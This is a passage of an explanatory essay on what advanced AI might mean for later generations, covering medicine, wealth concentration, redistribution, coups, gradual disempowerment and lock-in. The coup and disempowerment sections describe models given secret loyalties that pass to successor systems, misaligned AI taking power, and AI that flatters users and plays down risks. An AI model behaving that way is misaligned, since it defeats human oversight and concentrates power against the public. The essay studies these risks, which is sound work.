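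The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of 118.7 mL. Patients typically notice a change of about 80 mL or more. Side effects included rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

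This is a good result, but it comes from comparing groups of about 18 people over 12 weeks, in a disease that patients live with for years. Larger and longer trials could find a smaller effect or none. The time saved also came before the trials began. Suppose a drug normally takes 12 years from target to approval and the first stage takes four of them. Cutting that stage to 18 months would still leave nine and a half years, only about a fifth less than before, because of the weak-link problem: the other stages would take as long as they do now. *TechBio 3.0* still counts rentosertib among the first AI-designed drugs to get positive phase 2 results in a randomized trial, so Amodei's prediction goes far beyond what AI has achieved so far. Insilico's success also came from a specialised drug-design system, which is relevant to whether narrower AI could provide the same benefits.

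Even if Amodei's prediction is right, distant generations would gain less than it suggests, because he defines it as progress that human biologists would have made anyway. If the fast decade ran from 2030 to 2040, doctors in 2040 would have the treatments otherwise expected between 2080 and 2130. Someone born in 2150 would have them with or without AI. She gains only if medicine stays ahead of where it would have been without AI, or if AI finds treatments that people never would have found. Both seem fairly likely. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in the same short period, but his argument covers only the first decade.

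### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term existential security for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping the risk low matters at least as much as lowering it. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in every century, humanity has a 35% chance of getting through ten centuries and almost no chance of getting through a hundred. If the risk starts at 10% but halves every century, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 81%.

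AI might help bring about such a decline. It could spot a new disease early and design a vaccine within days, repair software before criminals attack it, or help rival states check each other's compliance with an arms treaty. Aaronson's suggestion that AI might save us from other dangers is a modest version of this claim. The strongest version is that a world without advanced AI deserves a very low score because the other dangers would eventually destroy humanity.

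The claim assumes that AI will help people who defend against catastrophes more than people who cause them. Jones's point that attackers need to break only one link is a reason to doubt this. The claim also assumes that whoever controls the AI will use it to protect everyone, and that the danger comes mostly from problems intelligence can solve rather than from rivals who understand each other well and still want to fight. The protection would have to last for centuries without becoming control that later generations could never change. Finally, AI would have to remove more risk over the long run than it adds, including any danger AI systems still pose after the transition. No evidence so far comes close to testing these assumptions together.

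### What the gains are worth to people who are already richer

A hundred dollars means more to a poor family than to a rich one. The more you already consume, the less each further unit adds to your well-being, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. This matters here because later generations will probably be much richer than we are, whatever happens with AI.

If consumption per person grows 2% a year, it will be four times today's level after 70 years. Suppose that utility, the economist's measure of well-being, is minus one divided by consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. Utility is then always negative, but only the differences matter. The table shows how utility changes if AI then multiplies these people's consumption by ten.

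| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | – |
| 4, after 70 years of ordinary growth | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 40, after a further tenfold rise | −0.025 | 0.225 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.025 |

The tenfold rise adds 0.225, less than a third of the 0.75 that ordinary growth had already provided. A person at today's level who became ten times richer would gain 0.9, four times as much. On this curve, explosive growth hardly matters to later people. If permanent weak links limited the rise to a factor of 3.6, people at 4 times today's level would move to about 14 times and gain 0.18, most of the 0.25 that unlimited wealth could give them.

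The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Many economists also use a logarithmic curve, on which a tenfold rise is worth the same to rich and poor. On that curve, the tenfold rise from AI would add 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the earlier fourfold rise, so AI would bring the larger gain. Economists don't agree on which curve describes people better. Neither curve accounts for goods that no amount of money could buy before, such as a cure for a previously incurable disease.

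The discount may not apply to longer and healthier life, for a different reason. Extra consumption has to fit into the same number of years, and you can only enjoy so much in that time. An extra healthy year gives you more time to enjoy everything you have, so it becomes more valuable as you get richer.

The formula so far counts every year of life as a loss, so utility also has to include the value of being alive. Suppose we add 2 to each year's utility. A year at today's consumption is then worth 1, and a year at four times that level is worth 1.75. For a person who lives 80 years at the higher level, a further tenfold rise in consumption adds 80 × 0.225 = 18 over her life. Twenty more healthy years add 20 × 1.75 = 35, and about ten would match the tenfold rise. The 2 is invented, and a smaller number would make the extra years worth less. Very long lives might also become dull, or the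 added years might be spent mostly in poor health. Still, the calculation suggests that health could easily be the larger part of what AI offers people who are already well off.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon, which rests on the life expectancy of people alive today. Yet Häggström agrees that the prospects for radically longer lives would look excellent if someone built a superintelligence that shared human aims. Later generations would gain from that too, unless medicine had already conquered ageing without AI.

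The discount also doesn't apply to existential security, because security protects whole years of life. Suppose the same person faces a 25% chance of dying at 40 in a catastrophe. Removing that danger gives her a one-in-four chance of gaining 40 years, each worth 1.75. Her expected gain is 17.5, almost as much as from the tenfold rise in consumption. The value of security to people whom extinction would prevent from existing depends on whether existence can benefit anyone.

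All of these calculations are for a person with average consumption. If someone missed out on ordinary growth and still lived at today's level in 70 years, a tenfold rise in consumption would be worth 0.9 a year to her. Abundance could therefore matter a great deal to the poorest people of the future, if the owners of the AI don't keep most of it.

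## Who would own the gains

Most people live mainly on what they earn from work. The rest of an economy's income goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, land and shares in companies. As long as machines need people to run them, more machines make each worker more productive, and wages tend to rise as the economy grows. If AI and robots could do the work alone, most of the new income would go to whoever owned them. Later generations could then live in a very rich economy and receive very little of its income. Capture means that a small group takes most of the benefits, as would happen in this case.

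### An economy that belongs to the heirs

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel give a detailed account of how this could happen. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation unless a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy taxation interrupts the process. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital was of little use without extra workers to use it. As rich people accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. Trammell and Patel expect AI to remove this correction, after which "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest when the transition occurs", or to their heirs. Their argument depends on six premises.

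1. Machines can replace people in all work, or nearly so.
2. Capital keeps earning high returns however much of it there is.
3. Ownership is already very unequal when this begins.
4. Some people go on saving more and earning higher returns than others.
5. Fortunes pass largely intact from owners to heirs.
6. Property rights hold, people own the capital, and governments redistribute little.

The first premise can hold even if machines don't take every job. It is enough that everything people buy has a machine-made version they find nearly as good. *What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why some paid work would survive: it can be efficient to leave people the tasks at which machines outclass them least, customers may prefer a human, and some tasks have a moral side. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described an experiment on customers' preference for human work to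 Patel in June 2026. People offered much more real money for an art print by a person than for one by AI. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but no less for the AI print.

A mild preference for human services could matter a great deal. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, imagines people who can get up to 10 units of well-being from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human services. Once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, more of them add almost nothing, so people spend nearly all their income on each other's services. Trammell still expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, because new machine-made goods will keep appearing. A Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that people would get tired of more horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers, without foreseeing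 the goods that were invented later. Imas replies that economists don't have the data on people's preferences needed to settle the matter.

Albrecht (2026) objects mainly to the premise about returns in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* Investors add machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If it loses 30% a year and savers want another 3%, it has to keep earning 33% a year however many machines there already are. Otherwise accumulation stops, and capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80% instead of 100%. This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share goes to zero, but it isn't very reassuring about inequality, because a rise in capital's share from 40% to 80% would still cut the workers' share from 60% to 20%.

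Ownership is unequal today. In 2023 the richest 1% owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by US households, and the poorer half owned 1%. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. They expect incomes in an automated economy to be even more unequal than wealth is now, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in inexpensive homes, which add nothing to the output of robots.

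If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Small differences in saving or returns would keep it rising. If two families start with equal wealth and earn a 20% return, but one saves 90% of its income and the other 50%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year, and after 50 years the first family is about 33 times richer. Today, a child of the second family could partly make up for this by working or starting a company. Trammell and Patel expect both routes to close once AI does the work and founds the companies. They also expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the fortune, because a family that spent its capital could never earn it back.

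The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows but doubts that the world it describes will come about. He asks why people would remain the owners. He argues that if AIs are allowed to own property, those instructed to maximize returns will out-earn human investors and end up with almost everything. He also sees no reason to expect anyone to respect a legal claim to a galaxy. If he is right, the heirs of today's rich could lose their fortunes too, but that would not make other people's shares larger.

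### What people would earn

People without capital might still do well from wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what they would earn in the long run. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, makes three main assumptions.

- Given enough computing power, AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines that it controls.
- Computing power grows without limit.
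- Markets are competitive, so that workers and computers each earn what they add to output.

In the simplest version, where growth depends on every kind of work, total output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Total wages are A × H, because no employer pays a worker more than the cost of the computing that could replace her. Suppose A is 1 and H is 100. When Q is 100, computers and workers each produce 100, so workers get half of the total output of 200. When Q reaches 9,900, output is 10,000 and workers get 1%. As Q grows further, their share approaches zero, but their total wages stay at 100.

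Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AI. Some workers could always produce things the old way, without AI. If they produced more that way than they earned in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. This result applies to workers as a group, so people with particular skills can still lose. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land or energy too, workers who left the AI economy would have to compete with the owners of AI for those inputs, and total wages could fall.

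Stagnant wages would be a poor result for later generations, whose wages would probably have grown without AI. But Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so that better technology multiplies the output of people and computers alike. In his model, wages then grow as fast as technology. If 1% more research eventually raises technology by 0.32%, as estimated earlier, then 20% annual growth in computing power would raise wages by about 6% a year and output by about 26%. After 75 years wages would be about 100 times higher, compared with four times at ordinary growth of 2%. Labour's share of income would still go to zero, but even people who owned nothing would be very rich by today's standards.

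### The figures so far

Workers have long received roughly 60% of income. Trammell and Patel say that capital's share in rich countries historically ranged from 20% to 40% but recently reached 44% in US business outside farming. Imas told Patel that economists disagree about whether labour's share has really fallen, because accounting rules have changed, and he cited work that finds no fall when the rules are held constant. Any decline began well before generative AI, so it is weak evidence of what AI will do to labour's share.

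The long stability of these shares is weak evidence too, because fully automating a whole supply chain would be new. Trammell argued in the same interview that nobody has yet automated anything completely. If you count the work that goes into components and machinery, labour still gets about half the value of US computers and electronics.

There are clearer signs of concentration. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, according to Trammell and Patel. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. A few AI developers won't necessarily keep most of the profits, though. Trammell and Patel point out that the gains from railways went mostly to people who bought and sold the goods trains carried,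 and less to the railways' owners.

The income gap between rich and poor countries could stop closing. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines could make their many workers more productive. If robots don't need workers, that advantage disappears, and each country's income depends mostly on the capital it starts with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

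### Whether a small share is enough

Zvi would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. A tiny share of a much larger economy could give a person most of the benefit that money can bring. If output grows a thousandfold and 1% of it is shared equally among an unchanged population, each person receives ten times today's average income. On the steeper of the two utility curves used earlier, that tenfold rise is worth 0.9, and unlimited wealth would add only another 0.1.

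The result changes a lot with the details.

| What happens | Payment per person (today's average income = 1) |
|---|---|
| Output grows 1,000 times and everyone shares 1% | 10 |
| The same, with ten times as many people | 1 |
| The same as the first row, but only AI-owning countries with a fifth of the world's people share the 1% | 50 there, 0 elsewhere |
| Output grows 3.6 times, because some tasks always need people | 0.036 |

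In the last row, people would still earn good wages from the tasks that machines couldn't do, which makes that outcome less alarming than it may seem. The payment in the first row is less generous when compared with a world that never builds advanced AI, where average income would still rise tenfold in about 116 years at 2% growth a year. For someone born after that, ten times today's income is a gain only if ordinary growth would have stopped or if the payment keeps rising with the economy.

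A person can also become ten times richer and still lose access to things whose supply is fixed. Trammell's examples include natural beaches, historical artifacts and cleared flight paths. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on seaside land, a group that receives 80% of all income can buy 80% of the coast. If the group's share of income falls to 1%, it can buy only 1% of the coast, however much else its members can afford. The same is roughly true of contests, where your spending matters only relative to your opponent's. A tenfold rise in your legal budget is little help against an opponent whose budget grows ten-thousandfold, unless the evidence decides the case regardless of spending.

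This is probably a distant problem for basic needs. Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich will want ordinary houses around Kansas City, and the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But they expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of natural resources if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Farms and homes would then compete with factories for space, and a fixed payment might no longer cover food and housing, so the reply is weakest for the most distant generations.

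Payments also have to last. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier while democracy survives, because society would no longer need high rewards to get people to work hard. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects institutions to cope quite well just after full automation but then decay, because people no longer needed as workers would lack the leverage to defend them. If whoever controls the payments has a 1% chance each year of ending them for good, the payments have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. An ownership share in AI might be harder to take away than a yearly grant, but only if the courts still protect small owners.

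People in countries that own no AI have the weakest claim, because a national scheme pays only that nation's residents. They could still gain from trade if they had something to sell. They might gain more from medicine, since anyone can copy a drug once its patent expires, and it would be cheap to make in an automated economy. If most of AI's benefit is longer and healthier life, that benefit may spread more widely than the money.

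### Taxes, public funds and promises

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital at rates that rise with wealth. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on 5% after tax, capital taxed at 50% must earn 10% before tax. Investors then build fewer machines, workers have less equipment and wages fall. This effect is stronger when capital multiplies and moves more easily, and Trammell and Patel's argument relies on capital doing both. Albrecht is probably right about a period in which wages still matter. But he leaves out what the government does with the money, and once most income comes from capital, an equal payment to everyone could easily be worth more than the lost wages.

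When saving drives growth, a tax that discourages saving slows growth permanently, so later generations would inherit a smaller economy. If the tax cut growth from 10% to 9% a year, the economy after a century would be 60% smaller than without the tax. Most people would still be better off with an equal share of the smaller economy than splitting 1% of the larger one.

A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but Trammell and Patel note that it would still let ownership concentrate. They see more promise in taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to spend, so they would save much the same amount even if inheritances were taxed. Any tax on capital would need international agreement, because investors can move their money between countries.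 An investor who puts all new money into the lower-tax of two countries needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other if returns are 5%, but only a year if returns are 100%.

Public ownership would avoid some of these problems. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Trammell and Patel mention that a state could own all the capital and still let AI-run businesses compete. A public fund that buys shares early would give later citizens an inheritance whatever their parents owned, as long as no government spends it first. Foreigners would get nothing from the fund unless its rules included them.

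The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would work across borders. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them, for example annual profits above 1% of world output, now more than a trillion dollars. Promising early costs a company little because it thinks it will probably never have to pay. A properly drafted clause would be a binding contract, but by the end of 2025 no leading developer had publicly signed one. A company could also keep its declared profits low by reinvesting its earnings. If the history of railways is a guide, much of the money would go to businesses that use AI but have not signed a clause.

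In 2019 OpenAI adopted a stronger arrangement that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, giving the nonprofit about 26% of them and a right to more if the company's value rises enough. The nonprofit legally owns its shares, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act if it neglects its charitable purpose, but the cap was also legally binding and was replaced after six years.

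OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce that duty, so the people meant to benefit cannot. The law does not guarantee them the use of AI either. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right of access to AI, and proposes one that would extend to future generations. Such a right might give someone born in 2100 a good AI doctor or teacher, but it would not give her a share of the income from AI.

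## Whether the first winners could fix power and values for later generations

Taxes, public funds and legal rights help later generations only while somebody enforces them. A small group that controlled the courts, the police and the most capable AI could cancel these protections, and if nobody could remove the group, later generations could not restore them. This would be lock-in, which means fixing institutions, rulers or values so that later generations cannot change them. It could happen even if humanity survived and had plenty of wealth and excellent medicine.

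### Coups that need few people

Every ruler so far has needed other people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to collect taxes, engineers have to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three dangers.

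- A leader who already holds office could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to him personally. A president might replace officers and civil servants with systems that follow his orders whether or not they are lawful.
- An AI system could have a secret loyalty. An executive might train a model to behave normally until a decisive moment and then serve him. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
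- A few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's, and use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

These dangers could easily combine. The leaders of a company with a large lead could sell an army models that are secretly loyal to them, wait until the army depends on those models, and then take control of it. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several institutions.

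A reader commenting on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted on the forum LessWrong argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI too, because after pushing other people out, they couldn't easily use people to monitor it. A human coup would therefore make it very easy for misaligned AI, whose aims differ from its users' aims, to take power for itself. This risk gives a careful plotter a reason to hold back, but it makes a reckless attempt even more dangerous for everyone else.

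*PowerBench* (2026) notes that Anthropic prohibits helping to concentrate power illegitimately and that OpenAI prohibits helping to erode civic participation. The benchmark tests how much a model helps a user who wants to shift power, and whether that depends on the user's nationality or language, or on whether the user is a person or an AI agent. It doesn't measure whether power becomes concentrated. It is also more relevant to how customers use a model than to how insiders do, because whoever controls the training can produce a version that doesn't refuse.

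### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that governments and markets serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and markets also depend on people's work, which gives them an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

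A state depends on its citizens to fund it, guard it and apply its laws. If its revenue comes from taxes on their work, it gains by making them more productive. Its soldiers and police come from the population, so they may refuse to attack their fellow citizens, and its judges and officials can use discretion when a rule would be cruel. AI could do all three jobs. The government would then lose much less by ignoring its citizens, and could more easily stop protests before they grew.

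The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to answer to everyone else. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that democracy came from competition between states, not from moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. If AI does the producing and the fighting, countries will no longer gain a competitive advantage by educating and empowering their citizens.

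Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and it remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place first. But Norway still needed its citizens to staff its police, courts and ministries, so its example is limited evidence about a state that could run them without people.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop the process. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. The automated company can spend its profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect human jobs. Governments automate because they fear rivals that do. People who expect AI to replace them spend less on training, which makes them easier to replace.

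The process could stop at relative disempowerment, in which people live well, perhaps better than now, but decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions in some ways flourish more than ever but who have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't meet their basic needs, even as the economy grows. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

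*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, doubts that everyone would lose power, because people own the companies and hold public office. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and they would be few enough to agree on a remedy. The author puts the chance that all humans lose power, even though AI does what its users want, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

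This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose its influence, but later generations would gain little even if it is correct, because nearly all of them would be outside the few dozen and so powerless in either case.

The same notes sketch a version of the process that the author finds more convincing than expected. About 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down future risks. People adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control. Those who still want the truth are a shrinking minority, partly because they disapprove of the new industry and start fewer companies in it. Too few people want to stop the process, although they have the means to do so.

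Gradual disempowerment may leave people time to understand it and respond, but only if they notice it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they had already given up their authority. It also says that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and without one it is hard to tell whether it has begun.

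### Making an arrangement last

Tyrannies have always ended, because rulers die, successors change course, elites quarrel, subjects rebel or rivals invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do everything people can do would make it possible to remove these causes of change.

1. The founders record their values in detail, perhaps as AI systems that judge new cases as the founders would. Digital records can last indefinitely if someone keeps copying and checking them.
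2. AI systems that share those values run the institution. Other systems compare them with the stored originals and reset any that drift.
3. The institution uses surveillance and AI-run forces to prevent rebellion, and keeps backups in many places in case of natural disasters. If it already controls most of the world's economic and military power, no outside rival can overthrow it.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claim only that this is technically feasible if most of the world's powers agree to set the institution up, not that those powers will agree.

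Error correction is the best-supported part of the argument. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its founding values, each with an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, and restores them by majority vote. The chance that most copies are damaged between two checks is about one in 80 million. But this protects only against independent accidents. If the founders' instructions contain a mistake, all nine copies contain it, and the vote preserves it.

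The required stability is also far beyond anything in history. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be under one in a million. But a regime needs to last only a thousand years to dominate the lives of 30 or 40 generations, and a yearly risk of about 0.07% would give it an even chance of doing so. Such a regime would still have to be much more stable than past ones, but not nearly perfect.

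Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supported it. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who then co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*. That report answers some of the technical doubts, but its central claim can't be tested against past regimes, because none of them had staff who never died or changed their minds.

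Weaker forms of lock-in need no such technology. *PowerBench* cites 2026 work by William MacAskill and Assadi on how people with political power shape the institutions that keep them in power. Not every lasting arrangement is bad. A permanent ban on slavery would also fix a value for later generations, and existential security needs some protections that last. The danger is greatest when an arrangement also prevents people from finding and correcting its mistakes.

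### Rich, safe and far below the best

A future without tyranny could still waste most of what was possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that this could happen even in a "common-sense utopia." They imagine a hundred billion people living at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

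They compare futures with a "best feasible" one, in which things go better for humanity than in 99.99% of the possibilities. A "mostly-great" future achieves at least half of that value, and a "near-best" future, or eutopia, at least 90%. A single mistake that its inhabitants never notice could keep a society below half of the best feasible value, such as owning digital minds as property, or designing people for constant bliss when achievement and friendship matter too. The first settlers of space might claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach and use them badly. Most people since the beginning of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, which many of them didn't recognise as wrong.

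Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the idea with a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is 0.5, but the average value of a future is only about 0.03 because one low score makes the whole product low. Only about one future in a thousand reaches a value of 0.48, and about 1.5% reach half of that.

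The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society that is wise and free enough to do well on one of them would probably do better on the others. If all five scores were always the same, about 13% of futures would achieve half the value of the best one in a thousand. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model can't produce a negative value, although a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. It also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best, so improving the future would seem astronomically more important than surviving.

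The larger disagreement is about how to measure value. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future is worth less than half of eutopia if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They admit that this definition makes their conclusion counterintuitive, because it implies we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system.

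Most people would refuse that gamble, and a natural explanation is that there is a limit to how good a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a limit rarely makes a near-best future easier to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows roughly in proportion to resources. If it applies separately to good and bad things, a tiny share of bad things can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Many different futures could be nearly as good as the best one only if the limit applies to what humanity adds, after subtracting the bad from the good, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that view implausible. But someone who is more confident in refusing the gamble than in any theory of how to add up value can reasonably accept that view, or reject Moorhouse and MacAskill's way of measuring value.

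According to *Summary of William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against working on better futures is that it is unclear how much anyone can do about them. He suggests aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could steer itself towards a near-best future. Viatopia is almost the opposite of lock-in because it keeps choices open.

How far the future falls short of the best feasible one may not matter much to the people living in it. A contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow. People in a common-sense utopia would have far better lives than most people have now. The shortfall would be a loss mainly from an impersonal point of view, rather than a loss to them, whereas people living under a lasting tyranny would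 themselves suffer.

### Rivals, voters and AI advisers

Competition among powers makes it harder for one group to take over the world. It could also bring down a bad regime from outside, as it often has before. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an industry with few rivals, in which a handful of US corporations control the leading research while China's state spends heavily on AI, partly for military ends. Competition does little to protect citizens from their own government, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account it also pushes states and companies to replace people. An agreement among the rivals would relieve that pressure, but the lock-in scenario also starts with an agreement among most of the world's powers.

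*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to powerful AI is automatically safe, because somebody still has to monitor dangerous uses. It adds that concentration alone doesn't amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts those outcomes also has to explain why the means of correction would fail.

Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out one of those means, people fighting back. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it, as though society would reach catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a small example of people organizing while they still have the choice.

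He is right that the forecast should include opposition, but it also has to include why opposition works. Strikes, mutinies and refusals to pay tax work because they hurt the other side, and they would hurt it much less after full automation. Democratic control is therefore likely to be most effective early, while states and companies still need people's cooperation, and least effective later, when people can most easily see that they are losing influence.

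AI could strengthen ordinary people too. Someone who can't afford a lawyer might get excellent legal advice, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents, so a good assistant could help them keep up for a while. The study treats relying on AI as harmful only when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own.

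*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models mathematically how advice can weaken the person who receives it. It measures disempowerment by her original goals, as what she could have achieved alone at the outset minus what she can expect to achieve with the adviser. Under the model's assumptions, she can secure less and less by ignoring the adviser as its influence grows, even if her goals never change. A benevolent adviser can make up for this. The result is derived from assumptions, not observations of real users, but it suggests that access to advice is not enough and that it matters whose interests the adviser serves.

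Some evidence suggests that AI models' political advice can vary with the user. *PowerBench* cites a 2026 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that eight models, some from US developers, favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. Such a difference can affect what millions of people hear even if nobody planned it.

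### Surviving and benefiting

Even if humanity avoids extinction, future people may not benefit. The earlier example gave every existential catastrophe a value of 0, but a permanent tyranny could be much worse than that.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that building AI now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that a fraction t of the futures in which humanity survives are locked-in tyrannies with value V, while the rest are worth 100. The expected value is then 0.9 × [100(1 − t) + Vt]. The "never" option is still worth 10, which has to include the risk of tyranny without advanced AI.

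| Value of a tyranny (V) | Expected value of "now" if 10% of surviving futures are tyrannies | Share of tyrannies at which "now" only equals "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 89% |
| −50 | 76.5 | 59% |
| −1,000 | −9 | 8% |

A tyranny that is merely worthless would have to be very likely before "never" became the better choice, but a chance of less than one in ten is enough if the tyranny could contain enormous suffering. A comfortable future in which people have little influence would score somewhere between 0 and 100, depending on how much self-government matters when life is otherwise good.

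Unlike early extinction, a lasting tyranny would leave future people living under it. If their lives are worse than no life, the tyranny is a bad survival with actual victims. If their lives are worth living, the non-identity problem seems to imply that the people who made the original gamble didn't harm them. But the rulers who keep the regime going make particular people worse off every day, because they could free their existing subjects without changing who those subjects are.

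The risk of lock-in counts against building AI quickly only if a slower path makes lock-in less likely. More time might help people design better limits on power, but a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might also be strong enough to make its own rule permanent.

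## What later generations lose if advanced AI arrives later

A well-known argument about space suggests that later generations could lose an enormous amount if advanced AI arrives later. If so, they should also gain from having it sooner.

### Ten trillion lives a second

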